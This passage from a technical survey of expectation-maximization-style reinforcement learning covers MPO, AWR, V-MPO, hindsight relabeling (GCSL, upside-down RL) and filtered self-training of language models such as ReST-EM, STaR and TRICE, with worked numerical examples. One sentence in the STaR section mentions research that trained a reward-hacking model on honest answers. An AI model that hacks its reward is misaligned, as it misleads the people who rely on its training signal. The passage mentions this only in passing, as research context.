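The two-route task illustrates this omission. The long route is better, but at first it succeeds less often than the short route because the starting policy seldom turns left at the junction. With a fixed temperature of 0.1, a full E-step accounts for q also changing the turn. It assigns the long route a value of 0.67, after subtracting the penalty for that change, and the resulting q takes that route 85% of the time. The partial E-step assigns the long route a value of 0.18, its success rate under the old policy, and the resulting q takes it only 4% of the time.

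If the M-step fits q exactly, the next round corrects most of this. The policy now turns left more than 99% of the time, so the long route's value is 0.90 and its share rises to 68%. A partial E-step takes several rounds to do what a full one would do at once, but it needs only ordinary action values.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that a variant of this procedure never lowers F from one round to the next. They assume exact action values, a fixed penalty instead of a KL limit, no prior on the parameters, and an M-step consisting of a single, sufficiently small gradient step. The gain in each round is then at least proportional to the size of the gradient. They conclude that the values converge to a local maximum, but they show only that the loop stops improving where the gradient vanishes. The proof does not cover the algorithm used in their experiments, which has learned action values,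 hard KL limits and many gradient steps per round.

In the tabular case with exact values, weighting by exp(Q/η) never lowers the average Q in any state. By the same argument as for an exact refit, q is therefore at least as good as the old policy in every state, and so is the mixture from the limited M-step.

### Averaging before exponentiating

The exponential function is increasing, so exp(Q/η) ranks the actions as Q does at any temperature η. Each E-step multiplies the odds of action a against action b by exp((Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/η), which does not depend on the spread of either action's returns.

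A sampled return does not have this property. In the three-action example, suppose A earns its average of 1 by returning 10 in a tenth of its runs and 0 otherwise, while C always returns 3. At a temperature of 1.83, A's average exponential weight is 24.5 and C's is 5.15, so the worst action gets the highest weight. With Q in the exponent instead, A's weight is 1.73 and C's is still 5.15.

In practice the agent has to estimate Q, and errors in the estimate partly undo this advantage. Suppose the estimate is an average over n independent runs with roughly normal errors. Averaged over repetitions of the experiment, the exponential weight then corresponds to a value of about

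Q + Var(G)/(2nη).

A single sampled return is the case n = 1. Averaging 100 returns before exponentiating reduces the bonus for variable outcomes by a factor of 100 but does not remove it.

A neural network's errors may not shrink in this way. The E-step uses the network to evaluate newly sampled actions, some of them unlike anything in the buffer, and gives the most weight to those whose values the network overestimates. An agent that collects new runs will try these actions more often and obtain data that can correct the estimates, but with a fixed dataset, the errors go uncorrected.

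In *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, a follow-up to MPO, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) provide evidence that these errors matter. On test functions with known values, they effectively removed the limit on how far the policy's mean could move. When they had to learn the values for a simulated robot, the tightest of the three limits they compared (0.001) worked best. Without any KL limits, learning became unstable and final performance was considerably lower. In another task, a limit that was too tight slowed learning.

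Fellows and colleagues raise a different concern, that MPO is among the EM methods that favor risk-seeking policies. They argue that, because of the direction of the KL divergence, fitting a policy to a reward-weighted target reduces the influence of very negative rewards. MPO does account for bad luck in the environment, since a disaster that follows an action lowers that action's Q-value in proportion to the disaster's size and probability. But the problem can arise in the M-step if the policy class is too limited. With a temperature of 1, actions worth −10 and −1,000 both have weights close to zero next to an action worth 0. If a network must put probability on one of them to cover better actions nearby, the M-step objective barely favors the action worth −10.

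### Relatives of MPO

Peters, Mülling and Altün introduced relative entropy policy search (REPS) in 2010. REPS also derives exponential weights and a temperature from a KL limit, but applies the limit to the joint distribution of states and actions. MPO fixes the states to those in the buffer and changes only the action probabilities in each one, so it can compare many actions in the same state without returning to it in the environment.

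The exponent in REPS contains the Bellman error, which is the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* that REPS uses a linear value function, which it must find by solving a complicated dual problem. If the Bellman error is estimated from a single observed transition, the randomness of that transition also enters the exponent.

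Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the method of Peng and colleagues, is simpler. It fits a state value V to the returns in a replay buffer and then fits the policy to the recorded actions with weights

exp( (G − V(s)) / β ),

where G is the return after the action and β is the temperature. *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, a 2021 paper on a related method, describes the advantage in AWR in terms of an expected return. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) is right about the derivation, in which the return is the expected one. The algorithm, however, exponentiates one sampled return for each recorded action, or a partly averaged version that combines observed rewards with estimated values. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their single-sample estimate is biased because the expectation belongs inside the exponent, but report that it works well in their experiments.

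AWR fixes β at 0.05 and caps every weight at 20, which limits the influence of a lucky run. Even with the cap, a worse action can get a larger average weight than a better one. Suppose a safe action always returns 0, while a gamble returns 1 with probability 15% and −0.2 otherwise, for an average of −0.02. If the policy chooses each action half the time, the average weight is 1.2 for the safe action and 3.0 for the gamble. Without the cap, the gamble's average weight would be about 90 million.

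Subtracting V(s) does not change the fit for a policy stored as a table, because it multiplies the weights of all actions in a state by the same factor. For a neural network, it changes how much each state counts, and without it, states with high returns dominate the fit at the expense of the others. Peng and colleagues found that removing either the subtraction or the data from older policies noticeably worsened the results.

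These changes made a large difference in a comparison with reward-weighted regression. On a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, AWR reached an average return of 9,136 and reward-weighted regression 1,400. On a humanoid task, AWR reached 4,996 and reward-weighted regression 509, while soft actor-critic, a leading method at the time, reached 8,048. Each figure averages five training runs. Most of these simulations have deterministic physics, so they are a weak test of whether AWR overvalues actions that turned out well by chance.

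*V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) adapts MPO to learn from recent runs of the current policy. It keeps the temperature dual and the KL limit on the fit, but learns only state values. Its exponent contains a sampled advantage, which is the sum of the rewards over the next n steps and the estimated value of the state reached, minus the value of the starting state. V-MPO also discards the lower half of the advantages in each batch, which Song and colleagues report improves learning substantially. They justify this on the grounds that their framework allows any transformation that preserves rank.

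The transformation preserves the ranking of individual samples, but not the ranking of actions by expected value. In the five-state task with an even split, the advantages are 7.5 and −12.5 for the risky action and 3.5 and 1.5 for the safe one. The upper half contains only 7.5 and 3.5, which excludes every loss from the risky action. At a temperature of 5, the weights give the risky action a 69% share, although its average return is lower. The KL limit on the fit slows the shift toward the risky action but does not reverse it.

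The follow-up paper by Abdolmaleki and colleagues returns to learned action values and generalizes the weights. One version weights the sampled actions by their rank in Q instead of by exponentiated Q-values. The two versions performed about equally well, and the paper recommends the exponential one because its temperature is easier to set.

The paper also changes how the M-step fits a normal distribution. Suppose the policy has mean 0 and variance 1, the best action is 3, and the value of action a is −(a − 3)²/4. At a temperature of 1, the weighted actions have mean 1 and variance 0.67. An ordinary fit uses both numbers, so exploration narrows while the best action is still far away. The new method computes the variance around the old mean instead, which gives 1.67. Exploration then widens while the policy is moving and narrows once it is near the best action.

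| Method | Quantity in the weight | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| REPS | Exponentiated Bellman error | KL limit on states and actions jointly |
| AWR | Exponentiated sampled return minus state value | Fixed temperature, capped weights |
| MPO | Exponentiated learned action value | KL limits on q and on the fit |
| V-MPO | Exponentiated sampled advantage, upper half only | KL limits on q and on the fit |
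| Relative entropy regularized policy iteration | Learned action value, exponentiated or ranked | As in MPO, with the mean and the spread fitted separately |

### The control experiments

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO in 2018 on 18 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run, using the same optimization settings throughout. On average, MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories, or about a million time steps, to reach its best performance. In several tasks, PPO took about ten times as long. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO reached PPO's final performance after about 70,000 trajectories, while PPO needed about a million.

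Much of this advantage came from reusing old data through a learned Q, which PPO does not do. A policy-gradient method with the same Q estimates and several sampled actions per state also performed well, but only when the researchers tuned its bonus for randomness to each task. The KL limits themselves therefore contributed stable learning without such tuning. Sampling only one action per state gave the worst result among methods that reused old data.

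MPO was less impressive on five Atari games, where it used the same settings as in the control tasks. It equaled the best listed score in Pong, with 20.9 points, but scored 360.5 in Breakout against 748 for C51, a method that learns the whole distribution of returns. Peng and colleagues left MPO out of their comparison because they found no public code that matched its published control results and could not match them with their own implementation.

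The follow-up study further supports the approach, although it comes largely from the same researchers. It uses the same settings for 31 control tasks, including a humanoid task whose returns reach about 4 million. The new method was the only one compared that solved all three obstacle courses. It ran on a single workstation, whereas earlier work had used 32 to 128 parallel processes to collect data. Song and colleagues reported that V-MPO scored higher than any previously published method on two collections of games, with one agent learning all the games in a collection.

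### The method in 2025 and 2026

Recent work in two fields still cites this family of methods. *EXIMO* (2026), which studies exploration for vision-language-action robot policies, cites MPO. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) cites REPS and V-MPO alongside methods for training language models. These citations alone do not show that either paper uses MPO's update.

This mathematical form is currently used in language-model training, which often maximizes reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. The exact solution is the reference model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/temperature). If the action is a complete answer and a checker always gives the same answer the same reward, that reward is the action value, so exponentiating it preserves the order of the answers. If the reward varies between checks, for example because a judge is inconsistent, averaging several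 scores before exponentiating reduces the bonus that exponentiation gives to answers with variable scores.

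## When samples are relabelled with the goals they happened to reach

Filtering by success discards most runs when success is rare, and the waste is greatest when an agent has to learn many goals at once. With 1,000 possible goals, an untrained policy may reach the intended one in only one run out of 1,000. But a run that misses its intended goal still shows a way to reach the place where it ended, so a learner can keep the run and relabel it with that place as the goal.

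This technique is called hindsight relabeling. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces it to a 1993 paper by Kaelbling and calls hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method, its most common form. The goal does not affect the environment's transitions, so a relabeled run is still a valid record of what the environment does. But the policy might have acted differently if given the new goal, so the run is not a sample from the policy for that goal.

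### Two algorithms that learn from every run

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, introduced goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). Its policy π(a|s,g,h) takes three inputs: the current state s, a goal state g and the number of steps h that remain. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent draws a goal, gives it to the current policy as a command, and records a run of T steps.
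2. For every pair of times in the run, the algorithm stores the earlier state and action, with the later state as the goal and the time between them as h. A run of 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples.
3. The algorithm fits the next policy to all examples stored so far by maximum likelihood, with equal weights.

The aim is to be at the goal when time runs out. Ghosh and colleagues point out that relabelling suits this aim but not the aim of reaching the goal as early as possible.

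Upside-down reinforcement learning uses a desired return as the goal. In *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) train a "behavior function" that takes a state and a command, such as "collect a return of 1 in two steps", and gives a probability for each action. In their toy example, one action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the next action gives a reward of −1, while another action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. To collect a return of 1 in two steps, the agent should therefore start with the action that gives 2, but to collect it in one step, it should take the action that gives 1.

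Training starts with random runs. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of the best runs so far and fits the behavior function to their actions, using the reward still to come and the steps left as the command. It then commands higher returns, setting the desired return between the mean return of the top runs and one standard deviation above it. During a run, the agent subtracts each reward from the desired return and each step from the time left. The algorithm adds the new runs to the stored ones and repeats the cycle. Srivastava and colleagues state that this method does not formally maximize the expected return.

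### What the relabeled fit computes

Ordinary refitting toward one goal g uses only runs that pursued g and reached it, so it multiplies the action probabilities of the policy for g by that policy's own action values. With relabeling, the examples for g come from runs that pursued all sorts of goals. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, use Bayes' rule to write the resulting update as

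π_new(a|s,h,g) = π_avg(a|s,h) Q_avg(s,h,g,a) / Σ π_avg(b|s,h) Q_avg(s,h,g,b), summing over all actions b.

Here π_avg is how often the agent took action a in state s under all commands combined, and Q_avg is how often those cases led to g after h steps. The update has the same form as an ordinary refit, but both factors come from behavior under all commands rather than from the policy for g alone.

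If the starting policy ignores its command, ordinary and relabeled refits give the same update in the first round, and relabeling has the advantage of using every run. From the second round on, an ordinary refit builds on the probabilities from the previous round, while a relabeled refit starts again from the average over all commands, which can erase most of what the policy for a given goal g has learned.

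### How averaging can make a policy worse

In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) describe the relabeled update as an averaging step followed by an improvement step. They prove that the new policy for a goal is at least as good as the average policy. But it can be worse than the old policy for that goal, and it can get worse with each round. In their first example, which has one state and two equally common tasks, one round lowers the returns by about 13%. More data or a larger network would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

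Another example has three actions and three tasks, but it is easy to work by hand with two of each. Action A sometimes completes the blue task and completes the green task 30% of the time. Action B never completes the blue task but completes the green one 40% of the time. Half the commands are for the blue task and half are for the green one. The policy for each task starts out optimal, so the agent takes A for blue and B for green.

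In the first round, the agent therefore takes each action half the time. B accounts for 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, of the runs that complete the green task. Refitting to these runs lowers the green policy's success rate from 40% to 35.7%, still above the average policy's 35%. In the next round B makes up only 29% of all actions, and the green policy's success rate keeps falling.

| Number of refits | Share of B under the green command | Success rate on the green task |
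|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 57% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 1% | 30.1% |

The improvement step multiplies the odds of B by 4/3. But once B is rare, the averaging step before it halves those odds, because half the runs pursue the blue task and never use B. Together, the two steps multiply the odds by about 2/3. B disappears unless more than three-quarters of the commands are green, and even when 90% are green, its share under the green command settles at only two-thirds.

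Averaging does no harm if different goals lead the agent through different states, and it can reduce noise if the goals require similar actions. It can do harm when goals require different actions in the same state. In a navigation test with two goals, Eysenbach and colleagues commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. Relabeled imitation learned a nearly optimal policy for the common goal but not for the rare one.

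### The smallest stochastic counterexample

Štrupl and colleagues found a failure in an even simpler environment, with two places (left and right), two actions and a single move. The left action leads to the left place with probability α and otherwise to the right place, and the right action does the reverse. Each place is the commanded goal half the time. The optimal policy takes the action that matches the command, so it succeeds with probability α.

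Suppose α is 0.6 and the agent makes 100 moves, 50 with each action. The left action ends on the left 30 times, and the right action ends there 20 times. Relabeling therefore assigns 50 runs to the left place, and 60% of them used the left action. Likewise, 60% of the runs assigned to the right place used the right action. The new policy picks the matching action 60% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Since the two commands are equally common, the agent again takes each action half the time in the next round, and the fit gives the same policy.

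| Number of refits | Relabeling every run | Keeping only runs that reached the commanded place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 52.0% | 59.7% |

The last column shows ordinary refitting, applied separately to each command. It multiplies the odds of the matching action by 1.5 each round. If the starting policy is optimal, ordinary refitting leaves it unchanged, whereas relabeling lowers its success rate from 60% to 52% in one round. Štrupl and colleagues found the same drop in simulations with 10,000 runs per round.

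They also prove a more general result for the last move before time runs out. If two goals have no best action in common in some state, and every action there has some chance of reaching each goal, relabelling cannot converge to optimal policies. The average policy is the same for both goals, so only the action values can make their policies differ. Relabelling would remove a wrong action completely only if the action's value were zero, but the value is positive because the action sometimes reaches the goal by luck. Ordinary refitting reduces the influence of lucky arrivals over repeated rounds, but relabelling gives them the same influence in every round.

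### Why a lower bound does not prevent the decline

Ghosh and colleagues had proved that GCSL optimizes a lower bound on the probability J of reaching the commanded goal. For a policy π and the policy π_old that collected the data,

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)D² + C.

J_GCSL is the average log-likelihood of the recorded actions given their relabelled goals. D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation, where total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. C does not depend on π.

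This theorem is compatible with the counterexample because raising a lower bound is guaranteed to raise the quantity it bounds only if the two were close to begin with. The EM bound equals its target at the current policy, but the GCSL bound may be lower than its target there.

In the one-move task, T is 1, so the penalty term is zero. If the old policy picks the matching action 99% of the time, its success rate is 59.8% and its J_GCSL is −1.85. The refit raises J_GCSL to −0.67, the highest possible value, but lowers the success rate to 52%. Ghosh and colleagues write that the bound holds with equality for the optimal policy, but here it is minus infinity for that policy. This is because relabeling counts every run that ended in the wrong place as a correct example, and the optimal policy gives zero probability to the action in those runs.

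According to Ghosh and colleagues, how much relabeling loosens the bound depends on the proportion of runs that need a new label and on how much these runs differ from those that reached the commanded goal. In this example, about 40% of the old policy's runs need a new label.

### Deterministic and nearly deterministic environments

The problem disappears if each action always has the same outcome in a given situation. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) give a full proof that one exact refit is then enough, as it is without relabelling, provided that the starting policy gives every action a positive probability. An action that cannot lead to g in h steps never appears among the examples for that command, so the average policy affects only how the new policy divides its probability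 among actions that can reach the goal. The result covers situations that can arise during runs and from which the goal is attainable.

This argument works only if the command includes the number of steps. Eysenbach and colleagues give discounted credit for reaching the goal at any later time. A slow route then has positive value even when a faster one exists, so averaging can do harm even in a deterministic environment.

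An imperfect fit can also lower the probability of success. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the loss over T steps is less than εT if the policy's total variation distance from the ideal fit is at most ε in every situation. With 50 steps and an ε of 0.01, this guarantees only that the loss is below 50 percentage points.

Many practical environments are only slightly random. The 2025 paper proves that after any fixed number of refits, the success rate approaches the optimum as the transition probabilities approach deterministic ones. In the one-move task, the shortfall is (1 − α)(2α − 1), which is largest at α = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points, and is about 1 point at α = 0.99. This helps explain why the method works well on benchmarks whose physics is almost deterministic.

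The theorem does not show that more rounds help. In the paper's simulation of a random walk over three positions, with moderate randomness, the success rate rose sharply, peaked after roughly one to three refits, and then slowly declined. In environments that are not close to deterministic, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a jump in the success rate.

Nobody has proved that the policies converge in general as the number of rounds grows without limit. Štrupl and colleagues bound the eventual error when either the starting situations include all those that matter or there is only one optimal policy. They also prove a general bound for a variant that mixes a small amount of uniform randomness into every refit, but the added randomness keeps the policy away from the optimum.

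### Restoring the guarantee

One remedy is to keep only the runs that reached the goal they were commanded to reach. The 2025 paper shows that the update then becomes reward-weighted regression, which converges to an optimal policy. However, the learner again discards most runs, so it learns more slowly.

Eysenbach and colleagues derive the same link from the other direction. Suppose the only outcomes are success and failure, and each state counts as a success with a probability equal to its reward. If the agent is always commanded to succeed, the average policy is the policy for success. The fit for that command then has exactly the objective of reward-weighted regression, and the relabeled failures train only an unused policy for failing. A user who cares about a single outcome can therefore issue only the command for that outcome when collecting data.

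For several goals, they propose a correction called normalized outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning. Besides the usual relabeled policy π, the learner fits a second policy π_N to the same actions without showing it the goal. The second policy estimates the average, and dividing by it leaves a quantity proportional to the action value. The new policy is

π_new(a|s,g) ∝ π_old(a|s,g) × π(a|s,g) / π_N(a|s).

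In the one-move task, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the matching action and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the other. The odds of the matching action therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, as in ordinary refitting, but every run contributes to the estimate.

When a run has several moves, the ratio still reflects what happens when the agent continues with the average policy. The version with a guarantee therefore also discards a run if its probabilities under the new goal's policy and the original goal's policy differ by more than a fraction ε. Eysenbach and colleagues bound the final shortfall by 2γε/(1 − γ)², with returns scaled to at most 1. At a discount factor of 0.9 this is 180ε, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.006. Their proof relies on a result for policies that switch almost completely to the action with the highest estimated value. This update only reweights the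 actions, so the proof needs a further step.

The main experiments omit the filter. Normalization improved the median result by only 3% on the original GCSL tasks, but by 149% when the data came from a policy that took a suboptimal action 95% of the time, and by 62% when the goals came from a skewed distribution. Averaging therefore does much more damage on unbalanced data than on balanced benchmarks.

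These remedies show that the guarantee comes from multiplying each goal's previous policy by action values measured under that same policy. A single fixed event ensures this, because there is no other command to average over, but it is not necessary, since an agent can refit toward many goals separately. Recomputing the value weights each round is not sufficient, because relabeling does that too and still lacks the guarantee.

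Upside-down reinforcement learning can nearly meet this condition by keeping a store of its top runs. If returns are only 0 or 1, the store gradually fills with runs that aimed for 1 and achieved it. Štrupl and colleagues note that the method then effectively becomes reward-weighted regression. If high returns are rare and attempts to get them often produce low returns, favouring top runs can lower the average return.

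*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) reports similar results from robot experiments. Its method always commands the best of several quality levels, so it does not average over commands during data collection. The paper compares 1,800 runs of the initial policy with six rounds of 300 runs each, with retraining between rounds. None of the initial policy's successful runs was as smooth as the median run of the last round. The gain therefore came from refitting, not from drawing more samples under an ambitious command.

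*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests relabeling on robot policies that follow written instructions. After 20 training steps, the success rate was 1.5% for a method that imitates relabeled runs, 22.8% for GRPO, and 29.1% for the paper's own method. The paper's method also relabels runs, but it weights actions by their advantage and corrects for the change of instruction with a single-step probability ratio. Multiplying such ratios over whole runs worked poorly, with 16.6% of the products becoming too small for the computer to represent and the largest tenth carrying 68.7% of the total weight.

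## Filtered self-training of language models

A language model that trains on its own correct answers also learns many tasks at once, one for each prompt. Filtered self-training pairs each answer it keeps only with the prompt the model was answering, so it avoids the averaging that weakens training on relabeled goals.

### Where chance remains in text generation

In text generation, each action is a token and appending it is deterministic, so an answer's success doesn't depend on randomness in the environment. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time and the checker makes no mistakes. An exact refit multiplies the probability of every correct answer by ten and reduces the probability of every wrong answer to zero. If we treat the whole answer as one action, the action-influence is 9, and the success rate rises by nine times its old value, from 10% to 100%.

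In theory, one round is enough for each prompt, but later rounds help in practice because samples are few, fits are imperfect, and training on one prompt changes the answers to others.

Chance still enters through the choice of prompts and through noisy checks, which may pass an answer once and reject it the next time. For agents that use tools, it also enters through the tools' replies, which the agent does not write. Suppose a search tool returns a useful page half the time and the agent fails without one. Every successful run then contains a useful page. If the fit included the tool's replies, the model would learn to predict a useful page every time, which is the error of optimism. The fit should therefore cover only the agent's own tokens. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) describes this masking as routine for coding agents.

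### One round of ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derive the loop from expectation-maximization and call their version ReST-EM. Their derivation follows Dayan and Hinton, with the answer as the hidden variable. One round has four steps:

1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, or 64 to each programming problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code on test cases, and discards the failures.
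3. The algorithm keeps at most 10 correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems do not dominate.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original base model on these solutions by maximum likelihood, and stop when the reward on separate validation problems no longer improves.

The fine-tuned model then writes the solutions for the next round.

The sampling in the first step departs slightly from the exact E-step. Singh and colleagues draw each token from the 40 most likely ones at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which is unrelated to the temperature in exponential weights. Sampling at this temperature raises token probabilities to the power 1/0.7 and then rescales them, which favors likely tokens. If the model gives one token 1.5 times the probability of another, that token is sampled 1.8 times as often. A model fitted exactly to these samples has a ratio of 1.8, and after three rounds the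 ratio is 3.3, even if both tokens lead to correct answers equally often. The sampling rule can therefore make the answers less varied even where the filter does not.

The restart in the fourth step is consistent with EM if every fit is exact, because the best-fitting parameters do not depend on where the search begins. Restarting does not discard the progress of earlier rounds, because the samples come from the latest model.

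In practice, each fit stops before convergence, so the result depends on whether training restarts from the base model or continues from the previous round's model. Generalized EM guarantees improvement if the new parameters fit the weighted samples at least as well as the old ones. A short fit from the base model may not meet this condition, so a round can undo part of the previous one. But restarting also limits how far the model drifts from the base model over many rounds. On programming problems, Singh and colleagues found that restarting and continuing gave similar results on the benchmark they trained for, but restarting transferred substantially better to HumanEval, a different programming benchmark.

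### The MATH and APPS experiments

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and, separately, on 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.94 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.34 for the largest. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points.

The models' own solutions were better training data than human-written ones. Part of the advantage came from having several solutions per problem, but the model's solutions still gave better results in a comparison with one solution for each of about 5,000 problems. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway.

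Training accuracy rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy on MATH improved little after the first round, and on APPS it fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH. To test whether repeated rounds were necessary, they drew three times as many solutions from the base model and trained on them once. This gave 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Drawing fresh samples each round therefore did slightly better, but chance could account for part of the difference, because Singh and colleagues did not repeat their training runs, and in another test a model trained on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000.

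The largest gains were on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Harder problems often provide nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that all 32 attempts fail.

### How the related methods differ

Many methods for training language models fit the same scheme, as Singh and colleagues point out. The methods differ in how they find good samples and in what they do with the model between rounds.

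| Method | E-step | M-step |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | A search procedure finds better actions than the policy alone would | Fit the policy to the search results |
| STaR | One most-likely answer per problem, with a hint if it is wrong | Restart from the original model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Many samples per problem, keeping the correct ones | A single fit, with no further rounds |
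| RAFT | Several samples per prompt in a small batch, keeping the best | Continue from the current model |
| ReST-EM | Many samples per problem over the whole dataset, keeping up to 10 correct ones | Restart from the base model |
| TRICE | A stored correct answer per problem, replaced when a new sample is correct | Gradient steps on the stored answers |

Expert iteration (Anthony et al., 2017) has the strongest E-step because its original version used tree search, which let the policy learn from actions it would rarely have chosen by itself. The other methods mostly depend on what the model already samples.

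Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *STaR* that, without hints, their loop stops once the model solves no new training problems. For each failed problem, they therefore give the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then train on this reasoning without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. A model with 6 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

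The hint lets the model learn from a wider range of problems, but solutions sampled with the hint in the prompt are then used to train the model on the prompt without it. Azarbal and colleagues changed prompts in a similar way when they trained a reward hacker on honest answers. In preliminary tests by Singh and colleagues, hints substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. *RL-STaR* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that such faulty steps become rarer with each round and that the loop converges to the best reasoner if the pretrained model is good enough.

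*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) introduces TRICE, which keeps one line of reasoning per problem in memory. Each time the model attempts the problem again, the new reasoning replaces the old only if it solves the problem. If the model solves a problem once in ten attempts, the stored reasoning changes about every tenth visit, but the problem contributes to the fit at every visit. TRICE is a form of Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that approach a target distribution through a sequence of random updates. The stored reasoning may be out of date, which biases the fit if the model changes quickly.

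Phan and colleagues tested TRICE by tuning a short sequence of vectors placed before each prompt, leaving the model's own parameters fixed. TRICE averaged 72.8% over 27 varied reasoning tasks, compared with 64.6% for plain rejection sampling and 62.0% for STaR. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rejection sampling scored highest at 77.9%, followed by TRICE at 74.7% and STaR at 53.5%. TRICE's more elaborate E-step therefore helped on some tasks but not all.

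### Average success and average log success

Filtering leaves open how much each prompt should count. Suppose a model has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two prompts and writes 100 answers to each. Pooling the correct answers gives 90 examples from the easy prompt and 10 from the hard one, so the easy prompt has 90% of the weight. The two prompts can instead be weighted equally by giving each correct answer to the easy prompt a weight of 1/90 and each correct answer to the hard one a weight of 1/10.

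Pooling correct answers across prompts and weighting prompts equally maximize different objectives. For a prompt with pass rate p, the average of ∇ log π over correct answers is ∇ log p = ∇p/p. Pooling multiplies this by p, because the number of correct answers is proportional to p, and leaves ∇p. Repeated refitting with pooled answers therefore raises the average pass rate. Equal weights leave ∇p/p, so refitting raises the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the pass rates. For pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

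If the model can fit each prompt separately, pooling the correct answers and weighting the prompts equally work equally well, since either fit produces only correct answers to both prompts. The choice matters when the prompts share parameters. Suppose the model uses method 1 with the same probability x on both prompts, and method 2 otherwise. Method 1 solves only the easy prompt and method 2 only the hard one, so pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 mean that x is 0.9. Method 1 then produced 90% of the pooled correct answers, so refitting to them leaves x unchanged. The average pass rate is 0.5 for every x, so no refit can raise it. Equal weights set x to 0.5, which makes both pass rates 0.5 and raises their geometric mean from 0.3 to 0.5.

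Equal weights can also lower average success. If method 2 solved the hard prompt only half the time, the pass rates would start at 0.9 and 0.05. One refit with equal weights would lower the average from 0.475 to 0.375. Pooling would instead raise the average to 0.487, but further rounds would push the pass rate on the hard prompt toward zero. Whether pooling or equal weighting is better depends on whether the user wants as many correct answers as possible or some success on every kind of problem.

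ReST-EM falls between the two. With 32 samples per prompt, the easy prompt yields about 29 correct answers and the hard one about 3. The limit of 10 correct answers per prompt reduces the ratio of the prompts' weights from 9 to about 3.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms maximize the average, over prompts, of an increasing function of the pass rate. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, maximizes the pass rate itself. Averaging the gradient over the correct answers to each prompt gives a function close to the logarithm. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, gives a function close to the arcsine of the square root. Sampling each prompt until a fixed number of correct answers appears gives the logarithm exactly, but collecting ten correct answers takes an average of about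 11 attempts on a prompt with a 90% pass rate and 100 on a prompt with a 10% pass rate.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what happens with a fixed number of attempts N. Its method, MaxRL, divides the summed gradients of the correct answers by the number of correct answers instead of by N, and skips the prompt if there are none. The expected result is the exact gradient of

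pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N,

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. With N = 1, this is average success. As N grows, it approaches average log success, apart from a constant. More attempts therefore change the objective as well as reducing noise. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies a prompt's ∇p. Only the ratios within a row matter.

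| Method | Pass rate 0.9 | Pass rate 0.1 | Pass rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | 1.1 | 8.1 | 14.9 |
| Average log success | 1.1 | 10 | 100 |

*RL2ML* (2026) builds further objectives between average success and average log success that keep this exact match with a finite number of attempts.

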